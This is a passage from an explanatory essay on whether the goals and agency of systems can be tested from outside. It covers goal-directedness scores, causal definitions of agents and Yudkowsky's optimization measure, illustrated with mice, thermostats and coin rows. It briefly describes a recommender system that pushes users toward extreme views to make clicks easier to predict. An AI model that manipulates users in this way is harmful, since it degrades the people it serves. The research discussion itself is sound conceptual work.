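These eight numbers are ordinary averages for groups of people. A new trial could check them all by asking patients which treatment they would choose and then assigning their treatment. A trial can test much of Mueller and Pearl's warning to men, even though the warning appears to be about unobservable pairs of outcomes.

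### Trusting the untested part

Pearl compares counterfactuals to Ohm's law, which states that the ratio of voltage to current in a resistor stays constant. Engineers trust the law even for currents they have never put through a particular resistor. Extending a rule this way is reasonable when it covers both the tested and untested cases, and when the tests would probably have exposed a false rule. Extending causal claims from drugs to obesity partly meets these conditions. Pearl calculates the effect of obesity with the same surgery on equations that he uses for drugs. He must also assume that obesity has effects of its own, but indirect tests can produce evidence against that assumption if it is false.

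The coin doesn't qualify, because the inert and two-way models both follow every rule of the formalism and predict the same result for every trial. Even a perfect record of predicting trials would not favour either model. Trials also cannot support the assumption both models make, that each patient has a definite outcome under the treatment she didn't get. Someone could accept premise 4 for what the formalism implies about interventions on groups and still agree with Dawid about individuals.

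A theory of goals therefore doesn't need every claim to be testable. It could match causation if some of its claims faced an external test and the rest relied on the same assumptions. But if two descriptions of a machine's goals implied the same behaviour in every situation anyone could create, observing its behaviour could not distinguish them, just as trials cannot distinguish the inert and two-way models.

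## Measuring goal-directedness by how well goals predict behaviour

People say that a cat wants to go out, or that a chess computer is protecting its queen, largely because this helps them predict what will happen next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of goals on this habit. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he used the term for systems whose behaviour people can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and he held that a thing is an intentional system only relative to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Someone taking what he called the intentional stance assumes that the system is rational, works out what it should want and believe in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone can instead take the physical stance and predict the system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

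On this account, testing whether something has goals looks like an ordinary experiment. One group predicts its behaviour by attributing goals to it, another group predicts without doing so, and the experimenter compares their accuracy.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adapts some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. For the neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

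They treat the two descriptions as rival hypotheses. A device follows a rule that links what it senses to what it does. An agent has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it, but makes errors at some rate. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A mouse reaches a fork ten times, with cheese on the left in five trials and on the right in five, and goes to the cheese every time. The device hypothesis has two unknown numbers, the chance of turning left when the cheese is on the left and the chance when it is on the right. The agent hypothesis has a goal (getting cheese or avoiding it) and one unknown error rate. If all values of these numbers are equally likely beforehand, the behaviour has a probability of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 under the device hypothesis and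 1/11 under the agent hypothesis. The probability that the mouse is an agent rises from 50% to 77%, because the agent hypothesis uses one error rate for both sides of the fork. If the experimenter had put the cheese on the left every time, one number would have been enough for either hypothesis, and the probability would have stayed at 50%.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The device hypothesis allowed the triangle to react in any way to the cell in front of it and its last move. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower figure means a higher probability, and a gap of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

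| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The fourth verdict depends on allowing the agent to change goals. If the observer assumes one fixed goal, the agent's figure becomes 92.1 and the verdict changes to "device". Orseau and colleagues accept this sort of dependence, saying that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also warn that if an observer penalises devices for the computing time they need, but doesn't penalise agents for the time they need to plan, everything may look like an agent.

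### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal with random choice instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a utility function U, at whatever level of skill fits best. Let π be the system's actual policy, D a decision, Pa(D) what the system observes before making it, and n(D) the number of options:

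MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π\*(D | Pa(D)) − log 1/n(D) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions, and E_π averages over what the system does. The maximum is over a set of model policies π\*. For each level of success at U that some policy can achieve, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its skill. Because the set covers every achievable level of success, an unskilled system can still count as goal-directed.

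At the fork, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side, each model policy goes to the cheese with some fixed probability. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model uses 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19 for the same mouse. The next table adds a rival goal, "prefers left", which depends only on the side where the mouse ends up.

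| Mouse | Where the cheese is | "Wants cheese" | "Prefers left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Either side | 0.28 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | Either side | 1 | 0 |
| Picks at random | Either side | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | Either side | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes left | Always left | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the two goals predict the behaviour equally well, and more trials of the same kind won't change that. To tell the goals apart, the experimenter has to move the cheese.

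A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 for "wants cheese", because one of the model policies goes to the cheese with probability zero. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and add that anyone who dislikes it can put a minus sign on the score.

The researchers tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, using policies that maximised reward for reaching a goal region. When the region was a single square, the reward function scored 37.8 (in natural units). When it was four squares, the score fell to 18.9, since more policies do well at an easy task by luck. The researchers then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the same behaviour. For the four-square region, it found one that scored 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest squares of the region,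 so a goal of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the rewarded goal did. Someone who inferred the reward from the best-predicting goal would therefore have got it wrong.

### How many goals fit the same behaviour

If moving the cheese helps an observer identify a system's goal, being able to redesign the whole environment should help a great deal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) analyses how much an observer can learn about a system's reward function, which assigns a number to being in each state, when the observer can decide where every action leads.

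The observer builds a world in which the states are paired and the system can either stay in its current state or move to that state's partner. Its choices show which state in each pair it prefers. One world tests every pair at once, so each world halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. In each remaining state, the observer then lets the system choose between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the system is indifferent shows where that state lies on a scale from worst to best. With 100 states, it takes about seven worlds to find the best, seven to find the worst and ten more to place all the others to within a thousandth of the scale.

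This method cannot determine the scale's unit and zero point, which make no difference to behaviour. It also cannot determine whether the system cares about anything at all, because a system that is indifferent between all outcomes could act in any way. Otherwise, it is about as close to a randomized trial as the study of goals gets, because the experimenter sets the conditions from outside and observes the response.

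But the method assumes that the system always does what is best for its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions, including all the system's mistakes. They prove that any reward function fits any policy if the observer may choose the planner freely. A mouse that always goes to the cheese might

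- want cheese and choose perfectly,
- hate cheese and make the worst possible choice every time,
- want nothing and go to the cheese regardless, or
- value doing exactly what it does, for its own sake.

All of these fit the mouse's behaviour in every environment, so Amin and Singh's worlds can't distinguish them. The calculation for the ten trials couldn't distinguish getting cheese from avoiding it either. Averaged over all error rates, the probability of the behaviour is 1/11 under both goals, because an agent that avoids cheese and always errs acts exactly like one that wants cheese and never errs.

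Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Given any explanation, a program can compute the behaviour it implies, and a few extra lines then turn that behaviour into "wants nothing and does this regardless". The program for this empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one available. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so "hates cheese and always errs" is about as simple as "wants cheese and never errs". The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because a language could be designed to make any given explanation short. They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would find sensible is considerably longer than the empty ones, because human error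 is messy.

The ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is to predict this mouse's behaviour, but it matters when someone changes the mouse's abilities. If the mouse hates cheese and its mistakes were corrected, it would start running the other way. Explanations that predict the same behaviour in every environment can therefore predict different behaviour after that intervention, although carrying it out requires knowing which part of the mouse is the planner.

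Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a practical example. An observer can usually assume that an animal is feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, and infer what it believes from what it does, but does not know what a language model believes or what drives it, if anything does.

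Even knowing the goal may not be enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Its observers know that it maximises the chance of a good result and that it has learned exactly how each treatment works in its present hospital. They want to know what it will do with patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. It may have learned either of two causal models:

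| Chance of a good result | Treatment A | Treatment B | The AI picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present hospital, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

The models make the same predictions about everything anyone has observed, so the observers can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that the advantage the AI sees in B could be anything from −40 to +80 points. The range narrows if the new condition was already common in the hospital, or if observers have seen the AI master several environments. The AI's past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice if the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not what, or if the observers have no idea how its real goal relates to the one they measure.

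### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a score such as MEG measures only how well some formal model fits a system.

One of their arguments is about how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it still go if it could only eat the cheese later? An observer can always make a proposed goal more specific by adding a condition. But experiments can answer many of these questions, for example by swapping the cheddar for cream cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. Some distinction will always remain untested, but the same is true of causal claims. Hernán and Robins accept that no description of a treatment is ever complete, and people still learn from trials.

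Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Moving at random then reaches the black hole as reliably as any other behaviour, so it is unclear whether the mouse is seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues have a good answer. They prove that a system always scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect, but they treat the score as evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Watching a prisoner in a locked cell, for example, tells you little about whether he would like to leave. Still, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how the model is set up. If the model includes which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always turns left scores a full bit for the goal of falling in from the left.

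Their third difficulty is that agents interact. If there are two mice in the grid, each one's best move may depend on what the other will do. When one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just can't smell well. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious obstacle in practice, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a lack of measurement isn't evidence that something doesn't exist.

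Every score is still relative to a goal and a set of variables that somebody chose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as an answer to the objection, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit. Two observers who agree on the mouse's options and the candidate goal will both get 0.28 bits, even if they disagree about mice in other ways. Physicists can measure speed even though it is relative to a frame of reference, but they also have a rule for converting it from one frame to another. Nobody has such a rule for converting a score from one choice of variables to another.

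Dennett defends the intentional stance, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, by comparing an Earthling who predicts people's movements from their beliefs and desires with a Martian who traces their paths physically. Without the intentional stance, the Earthling's success would look miraculous, because human affairs contain patterns that persist through all sorts of physical disturbance. Such patterns can be real even if people notice them only by thinking about goals. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this and still argue that several patterns may fit the same mouse. They don't object to using the measures as tools, provided that users state their assumptions. Their argument is therefore strong against the idea that a single number can measure how goal-directed something is, but much weaker against the claim that a particular goal predicts particular decisions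 better than chance.

### What a successful prediction tests

Claims of that narrower kind can be refuted. If an experimenter fixes the goal and the variables beforehand, a mouse that goes to the cheese half the time refutes "this mouse pursues cheese". The claim that the mouse has *some* goal is much harder to refute. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions. They avoid this by excluding actions from the variables that a goal can be about. This is sensible, but it is the theorist's decision rather than a result of the test.

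The procedure requires little theory. One forecaster could use goals and another could use anything else, and someone who had never heard of utility functions could count their correct predictions. Even the MEG formula treats the utility function as a guess to score, without assuming that the system contains one. Running enough cases is easy in a small grid, but MacDermott and colleagues expect the computation to become intractable in large environments. The computation also requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough.

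Agreement between rival camps is harder to get. A thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is too cold and off whenever it is too warm. The MEG formula gives it a full bit for each such decision, the same as the perfect mouse, because the formula compares the goal only with random choice. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, since "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would not attribute a goal to it. He thinks that talk of goals is justified when an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single mechanism accounts for just that range of behaviour. A thermostat has one mechanism that accounts for everything it does. Others have written rubrics, such as the scheme described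 in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which is derived partly from American case law and grades a system's purpose in levels, starting from purely reactive behaviour.

Everyone in this dispute expects the thermostat to behave the same way, so they would still disagree after seeing their forecast come true. The supporters of the confounder graph and the flare-up graph, by contrast, expected different recovery rates, and one side had to be wrong.

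Whether a successful prediction also confirms the goal therefore depends on what people think a goal is. Dennett's *True Believers* sets out two views of belief that apply equally well to goals. On the first, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has a virus, an internal fact that observers can guess at from outside. On the second, it is more like asking whether she has talent or style. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the second view to Dennett and Donald Davidson, and describes it as holding that to have beliefs and desires just is to behave in a way that others can suitably interpret as rational. Good predictions settle the matter for someone who accepts this view, but on the first view they are only evidence of a goal, because a lookup table could behave the same way. Both sides can use behavioural prediction as an external test of models of behaviour, but it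 tests the attribution of a goal only for people who already agree with Dennett.

Another limitation of the MEG score is that it describes behaviour only in the situations the system usually meets. A mouse that has only found cheese on the left can score perfectly for a goal that would stop predicting its behaviour once the cheese moved. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be those that still predict behaviour well after someone intervenes on the system's surroundings. Kenton and colleagues had already tried to define an agent this way.

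## Defining an agent by how it responds to interventions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The paper contrasts them with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plug that a plumber chose for the job. But if the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have chosen a bigger plug, while the rock would have stayed the same size.

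Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does, and so may count the rock as an agent. Their own definition calls for an experiment in which someone changes the world and watches how the system responds, as in Amin and Singh's method.

### A mouse on ice

The paper's smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

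Suppose an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese for a long run of trials, so that the mouse has time to learn:

| Ends up where it meant to go | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it sets off right | Chance of cheese if it sets off left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

In the third row, a mouse that wants cheese should set off left so that it slides right. A mouse that always goes right does just as well under the original conditions, but not under those in the second or third row.

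An ordinary causal graph of this world has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. A mechanised causal graph adds a variable for the mechanism that determines each of these three things. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy, how slippery the ice is and how often the cheese is on each side. An arrow from the ice to the policy means that changing the ice changes the policy. Here, a mechanism that responds to another is a sign that an agent may be present, although causal modellers usually assume that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others.

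The experimenter has to change the rule itself, because a mouse that has settled into a habit has no chance to adapt if she just pushes it to the right in a single trial.

### Finding the decision and the goal

Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for turning such experiments into labels. Applied to the mouse, it works like this:

1. **Find the arrows.** Change one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, and see what responds. The mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the location of the cheese.
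2. **Remove the later effects of whatever the policy responds to.** To test position, hand out cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that has learned this no longer adjusts to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Getting cheese has no later effects in this model, so the mouse's response to the cheese's location passes this check automatically.
3. **Remove the effects of the choice.** Carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. It now has no reason to adjust to the cheese's location, and the response disappears.
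4. **Attach the labels.** An arrow is "terminal" if the response survives step 2 and disappears in step 3. The variable at its start is a utility, something the agent values for its own sake, and the variable at its end is a decision.

The algorithm therefore labels the choice a decision and getting cheese a utility, and gives position neither label. The rock gets no labels, because its size doesn't change when someone widens the pipe.

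The algorithm checks whether the policy changes, but not whether it changes for the better. A mouse that took the worse option in every row of the table would get the same labels as one that took the better option. So the experiment can show that the mouse's behaviour depends on cheese, but it can't settle Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle about whether the mouse wants cheese or hates it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph if several assumptions hold. Agents must choose the best policy under every intervention and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. Experimenters must be able to make any variable follow any rule. Only decisions may have mechanisms that respond in the "terminal" way. They write that the procedure may produce false positives without these assumptions.

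### The agent as an intervener

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, treat an agent more like an experimenter who intervenes on a causal system from outside. An ordinary intervention, do(X = x), sets X to a fixed value, whereas their "intentional intervention", written do⋆(X⋆ = f(y)), sets X to a value that depends on what some effect of X would have been if the agent had done nothing. They represent this with two copies of the model that share the same random terms, one describing what would have happened without the agent and the other describing what we observe. An ordinary intervention is the special case in which the agent ignores the effect.

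In Compagno and Zennaro's heating example, a room's temperature depends on the weather and the heater, and nothing connects the weather to the heater. Yet in the records, the heater is on in bad weather and off in good weather. They take this unexpected association as a sign that someone is watching the temperature.

They also simulate such an agent. Good weather and a running heater each add 1 to the temperature, apart from a tiny amount of noise. Left alone, the heater is on half the time at random. The agent turns it on if the temperature would otherwise have been below 0.5, and off if not. This gives four equally likely cases:

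| Weather | Heater, left alone | Temperature, left alone | Heater, with the agent | Temperature, with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | 0 | On | 1 |
| Bad | On | 1 | Off | 0 |
| Good | Off | 1 | Off | 1 |
| Good | On | 2 | Off | 1 |

With the agent, the heater is on in half of the bad-weather cases and none of the good ones. A statistical test on 10,000 simulated records detected this association. However, the room is cold in one case out of four with or without the agent. In the second row, the heater would have come on by itself, so the agent sees no need for it and turns it off. Compagno and Zennaro don't require agents to be rational, so their test can detect an agent that is no good at keeping the room warm.

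A weather sensor wired to the heater's switch could produce the same records. Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge that the graph might be missing an arrow from weather to heater, and they infer an agent only by assuming the graph is right.

The test can also miss agents. If an agent sets the heater exactly as it would have been set anyway, the records contain no trace of the agent. An agent that sets it by coin toss creates no association with the weather, though it may change how often the heater is on. The test could therefore miss an experimenter running a randomized trial.

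Their smoking example relies on experiments and is more convincing. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. To find out which of them people smoke for, the researcher removes one effect at a time. By the simulation's equations, about 60% of people smoke at first. That figure stays the same when she removes the damage but falls to zero when she removes the pleasure, so they were smoking for pleasure. Animal psychologists use a similar idea in outcome devaluation, where they make a reward unattractive and see whether the animal still works for it.

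But the smoking experiment assumes that people smoke on purpose. Compagno and Zennaro also assume that the agent knows the true causal graph, which they say is reasonable for simple systems like a heater. This assumption can fail even for a heater. Suppose the heater is unplugged, and a woman who doesn't know this presses its switch whenever she feels cold. The obvious explanation is that she presses it to get warm, but their definition rules this out because it requires the goal to be a real effect of the action. They leave mistaken agents to future work.

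### What would show that a label was wrong

Much of this meets the conditions for an external test. A clerk could change the ice and count how often the mouse went left. The claim that the mouse adjusts to the cheese could prove false, although a defender might say the mouse needed longer to learn.

Experimenters can run many trials in a simulation, but the number needed for a thorough search grows quickly with the number of variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, checking whether one affects another could mean trying all 262,144 settings of the other 18. Outside a simulation, many of the necessary interventions are impossible.

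The results would also matter for predicting how a machine will behave. A system that recommends content for clicks may nudge users toward extreme views, because it is easier to predict what people with extreme views will click on. In an earlier paper, Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and colleagues proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, and judged this safe. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers build the model from past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people will change the model, and the system's policy will change with it. The system would then still be adapting to its influence on users, which the earlier paper's diagram did not show.

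The step from "it adapts" to "it is an agent" is hard to test. In Kenton's account, being an agent means responding to interventions in the right way, so if everyone agreed that a system responded to every intervention as a cheese-seeking mouse would, no further fact could show that it was not an agent. The confounder graph in the hospital example, by contrast, could turn out to be wrong, because people could count recoveries without using the graph. The proof rules out false positives by assuming that only decisions respond in the terminal way, but an experimenter would need some other way to recognise a decision before she could check that assumption.

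Knowing how a system was built might help identify the agents in it. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which a human and a robot share a goal, and the robot has to learn the goal by watching the human. Their algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this an error because they specified two agents in setting up the example. But someone who thinks of a close-knit team as one agent could accept the algorithm's answer, and no further experiment on the pair would prove her wrong.

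A better check is to test the label with new interventions. An experimenter could label the mouse an agent based on how it responds to changes to the ice, then predict what it will do when she blocks one of the squares. If it keeps heading for the blocked square, the label was misleading. This would be a fair external test of how widely the mouse adapts. Rival theorists could agree on it in advance but still disagree about how widely something must adapt to count as an agent.

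One reader raised this problem in a comment on the LessWrong post announcing *Discovering Agents*. The reader asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen. They doubted that such questions have objectively right or wrong answers, and thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents. Replying to another comment, one of the paper's authors said the definition's main value was conceptual, because the experiment could be run in principle, "thereby grounding our thinking", even if nobody could run it in practice. That's a reasonable defence of the definition, but it removes most of the comparison with randomized trials, which persuaded people because somebody actually ran them.

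### Systems that have stopped adapting

If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a thermostat on its own is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to software trained by reward. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished program generally isn't, because its policy no longer changes.

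This is a difficulty for the definition. A chess program that has finished training may beat every human player, and Dennett would attribute goals to it. People who worry about what a machine will do often have the finished program in mind.

Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, so someone looking for goals often has to include that process. In the LessWrong discussion, one coauthor applied this to the spinal reflex, arguing that it reflects a decision by evolution because it would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reply is consistent, but it makes the experiment much harder, because nobody can run human evolution again. Someone who doubts that evolution makes decisions will also see this as the kind of false positive that the test should avoid. The same coauthor suggested reserving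 the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without being remade. Humans would qualify, but an ant probably wouldn't quite.

It isn't always clear whether a policy has changed. A program with the rule "go to whichever side the cheese is on" will go left when someone moves the cheese to the left, even though its rule is the same. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights may act differently after reading that the rules of a game have changed. We can call this either a new policy or the same policy responding to new information.

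Leventov, another commenter, argued that there is no clear boundary between ordinary variables and mechanisms. He thought a mechanism might be a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it and people learn about it only by observing the variable it governs. The authors address this kind of worry by looking at repeated trials. The mouse's turn in one trial is an ordinary variable, and the habit it settles into over many trials is a mechanism. This works well for a mouse that learns slowly, but less well for people, who, as Leventov pointed out, can change their whole approach after a single event.

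In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues offer a more flexible answer by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. They borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. Someone who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. Researchers could measure how quickly a system adapts, how well it does so and which changes it can cope with. A trained chess program might adapt quickly to a new position but never to a new rule. People who disagree about whether the program is an agent could accept that description, which is more informative than a yes or no.

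### Boundaries and frames of reference

Slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), for *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, set out the procedure for discovering agents in four steps, starting with choosing the variables. The algorithm doesn't help with this step, and the choice affects the result. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what kind of thermometer is built, and that determines whether its readings are correct.

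| Variables in the model | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These labels differ in a regular way. If the modeller leaves out the real decision, the decision label moves to whatever the decision directly affects. If she leaves out the real goal, the goal label moves to whatever directly affects the goal. This gives at least a partial rule for translating from one choice of variables to another. Researchers have no such rule for goal-directedness scores.

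The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning programs, one part, the critic, estimates how good each action would be, and another part, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of this design contains two agents, while a coarser one contains only one. Kenton said in the LessWrong discussion that he expected different levels of detail to agree on whether there is any agent at all, though he had no proof. The paper, however, says the level of detail may affect whether the method finds agents.

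Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. They start from a definition with four parts, each of which requires the observer to make a choice:

- **A boundary.** A person holding a stick may be one system or two, depending on what the stick is for.
- **Being the source of its own actions.** A wall that falls over hasn't done so by itself if a wrecking ball hit it. Drawing on Kenton and colleagues, Abel and colleagues say that where an action originates depends on which variables are in the model.
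- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of doing exactly that. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires some further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether the goal helps us predict anything.
- **Adapting.** A program that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It isn't adaptive if only a change in the rule connecting inputs to outputs counts.

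The last of these explains why people disagree about finished programs. They can agree on everything the program does but count different things as adapting.

Abel and colleagues also call the choices "arbitrary", which goes further than their examples justify. The examples show that an observer has to choose a frame, but some frames may still be much better than others. An observer can better predict where a person will walk by drawing the boundary around her whole body than around only her left half. They suggest that predictive power might be a way to select a frame, but leave the choice of principle to future research. They present their argument as purely philosophical and say it still needs a formal proof.

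Causal graphs also depend on a choice of variables. Carey and colleagues define *direct* causation relative to a set of variables. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, its arrow goes straight to recovery in a graph that omits blood pressure, but not in one that includes it. The hospital trial avoids this problem because it measures the drug's total effect, which is the same whether or not the graph includes blood pressure. For the mouse, the comparable measurement is how much more often it goes left after the experimenter moves the cheese. People can agree on that number whatever frame they prefer, but they need to agree on a frame before they can use it to decide whether the mouse is an agent.

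## Whether optimization has an external test

The experiments on the mouse left a dispute about what counts as an agent. Optimization is a broader idea and might be easier to test, because a process can push a system toward states that rank high on some ordering without having a policy or any ability to adapt. Researchers mostly measure it by how improbable the result was or how reliably the system returns to it after a disturbance.

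### Counting bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed the measure based on improbability. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with an ordering of the possible outcomes and finds the share of them that rank at least as high as the one reached:

optimization power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose ten coins lie in a row, and a longer run of heads from the left is better. The first seven coins show heads and the last three show tails. Of the 1,024 possible arrangements, 8 start with at least seven heads. That is one in 128, so the score is 7 bits. The score rises by one bit each time the number of arrangements at least as good as the actual one halves.

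The same row gets a different score if the observer changes the ordering or the baseline, meaning the probability each outcome would have without any optimization:

| What counts as better | Baseline | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer run of heads from the left | Fair coins | 8 in 1,024 | 7 |
| Longer run of heads from the left | Coins that land heads 91% of the time | About half | 1 |
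| More heads in total | Fair coins | 176 in 1,024 | 2.5 |
| Longer run of tails from the left | Fair coins | All | 0 |
| This exact row, with all others tied | Fair coins | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |

Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) builds on Yudkowsky's measure and shows how much it depends on the baseline. Altair imagines space probes that land all over a foggy planet and then roll into clusters. Someone who has seen only the fog would be astonished by the clusters, but someone who knows the planet has craters would expect them. He concludes that there isn't always an objective way to measure optimization.

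A throw in the middle of the ranking scores 1 bit even though nothing pushed it there. Altair therefore prefers to measure the change from one state to another. For example, turning ten tails into the row above would gain 7 bits. Altair compares a single state's score to a voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points.

Like the mouse's goal-directedness score, this measure depends on the observer's choices, which doesn't by itself invalidate it. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) defends a related quantity, the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource into progress toward its goal, by comparing it to information, which depends on a prior. But the coins' 7 bits are of little use to someone who cares about the total number of heads, because rows that score 7 on the first ordering can have seven, eight or nine heads.

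A high score also doesn't show how the result came about. Someone who rethrew all ten coins until the first seven were heads would need 128 throws on average, and would score at least the 7 bits that someone else gets by placing the coins by hand. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure ignores the number of trials. Another pointed out that an apparently impressive score can be evidence *against* an optimizer. If any optimizer would have reached at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result must have come from something else, even though a result that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

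### Finding the ordering

The last row of the table is the most troublesome because an observer who picks the ordering after seeing the outcome can call anything optimized. For any outcome, some ordering ranks it alone at the top, and the outcome scores high on that ordering.

Yudkowsky raised this problem, asking how we know that no mind wanted a random-looking string of 30 coin flips. He answers that we can assume an optimizer only if doing so shortens the total description of what happens, and only if no description without an optimizer is shorter still. If a coin always lands heads, we can say just that, without adding that it wants to. He calls this an epistemic criterion, because a powerful enough mind could predict a human brain as a set of moving parts without needing to treat the human as an optimizer. Two observers could therefore apply the criterion correctly to the same person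 and disagree about whether that person is an optimizer.

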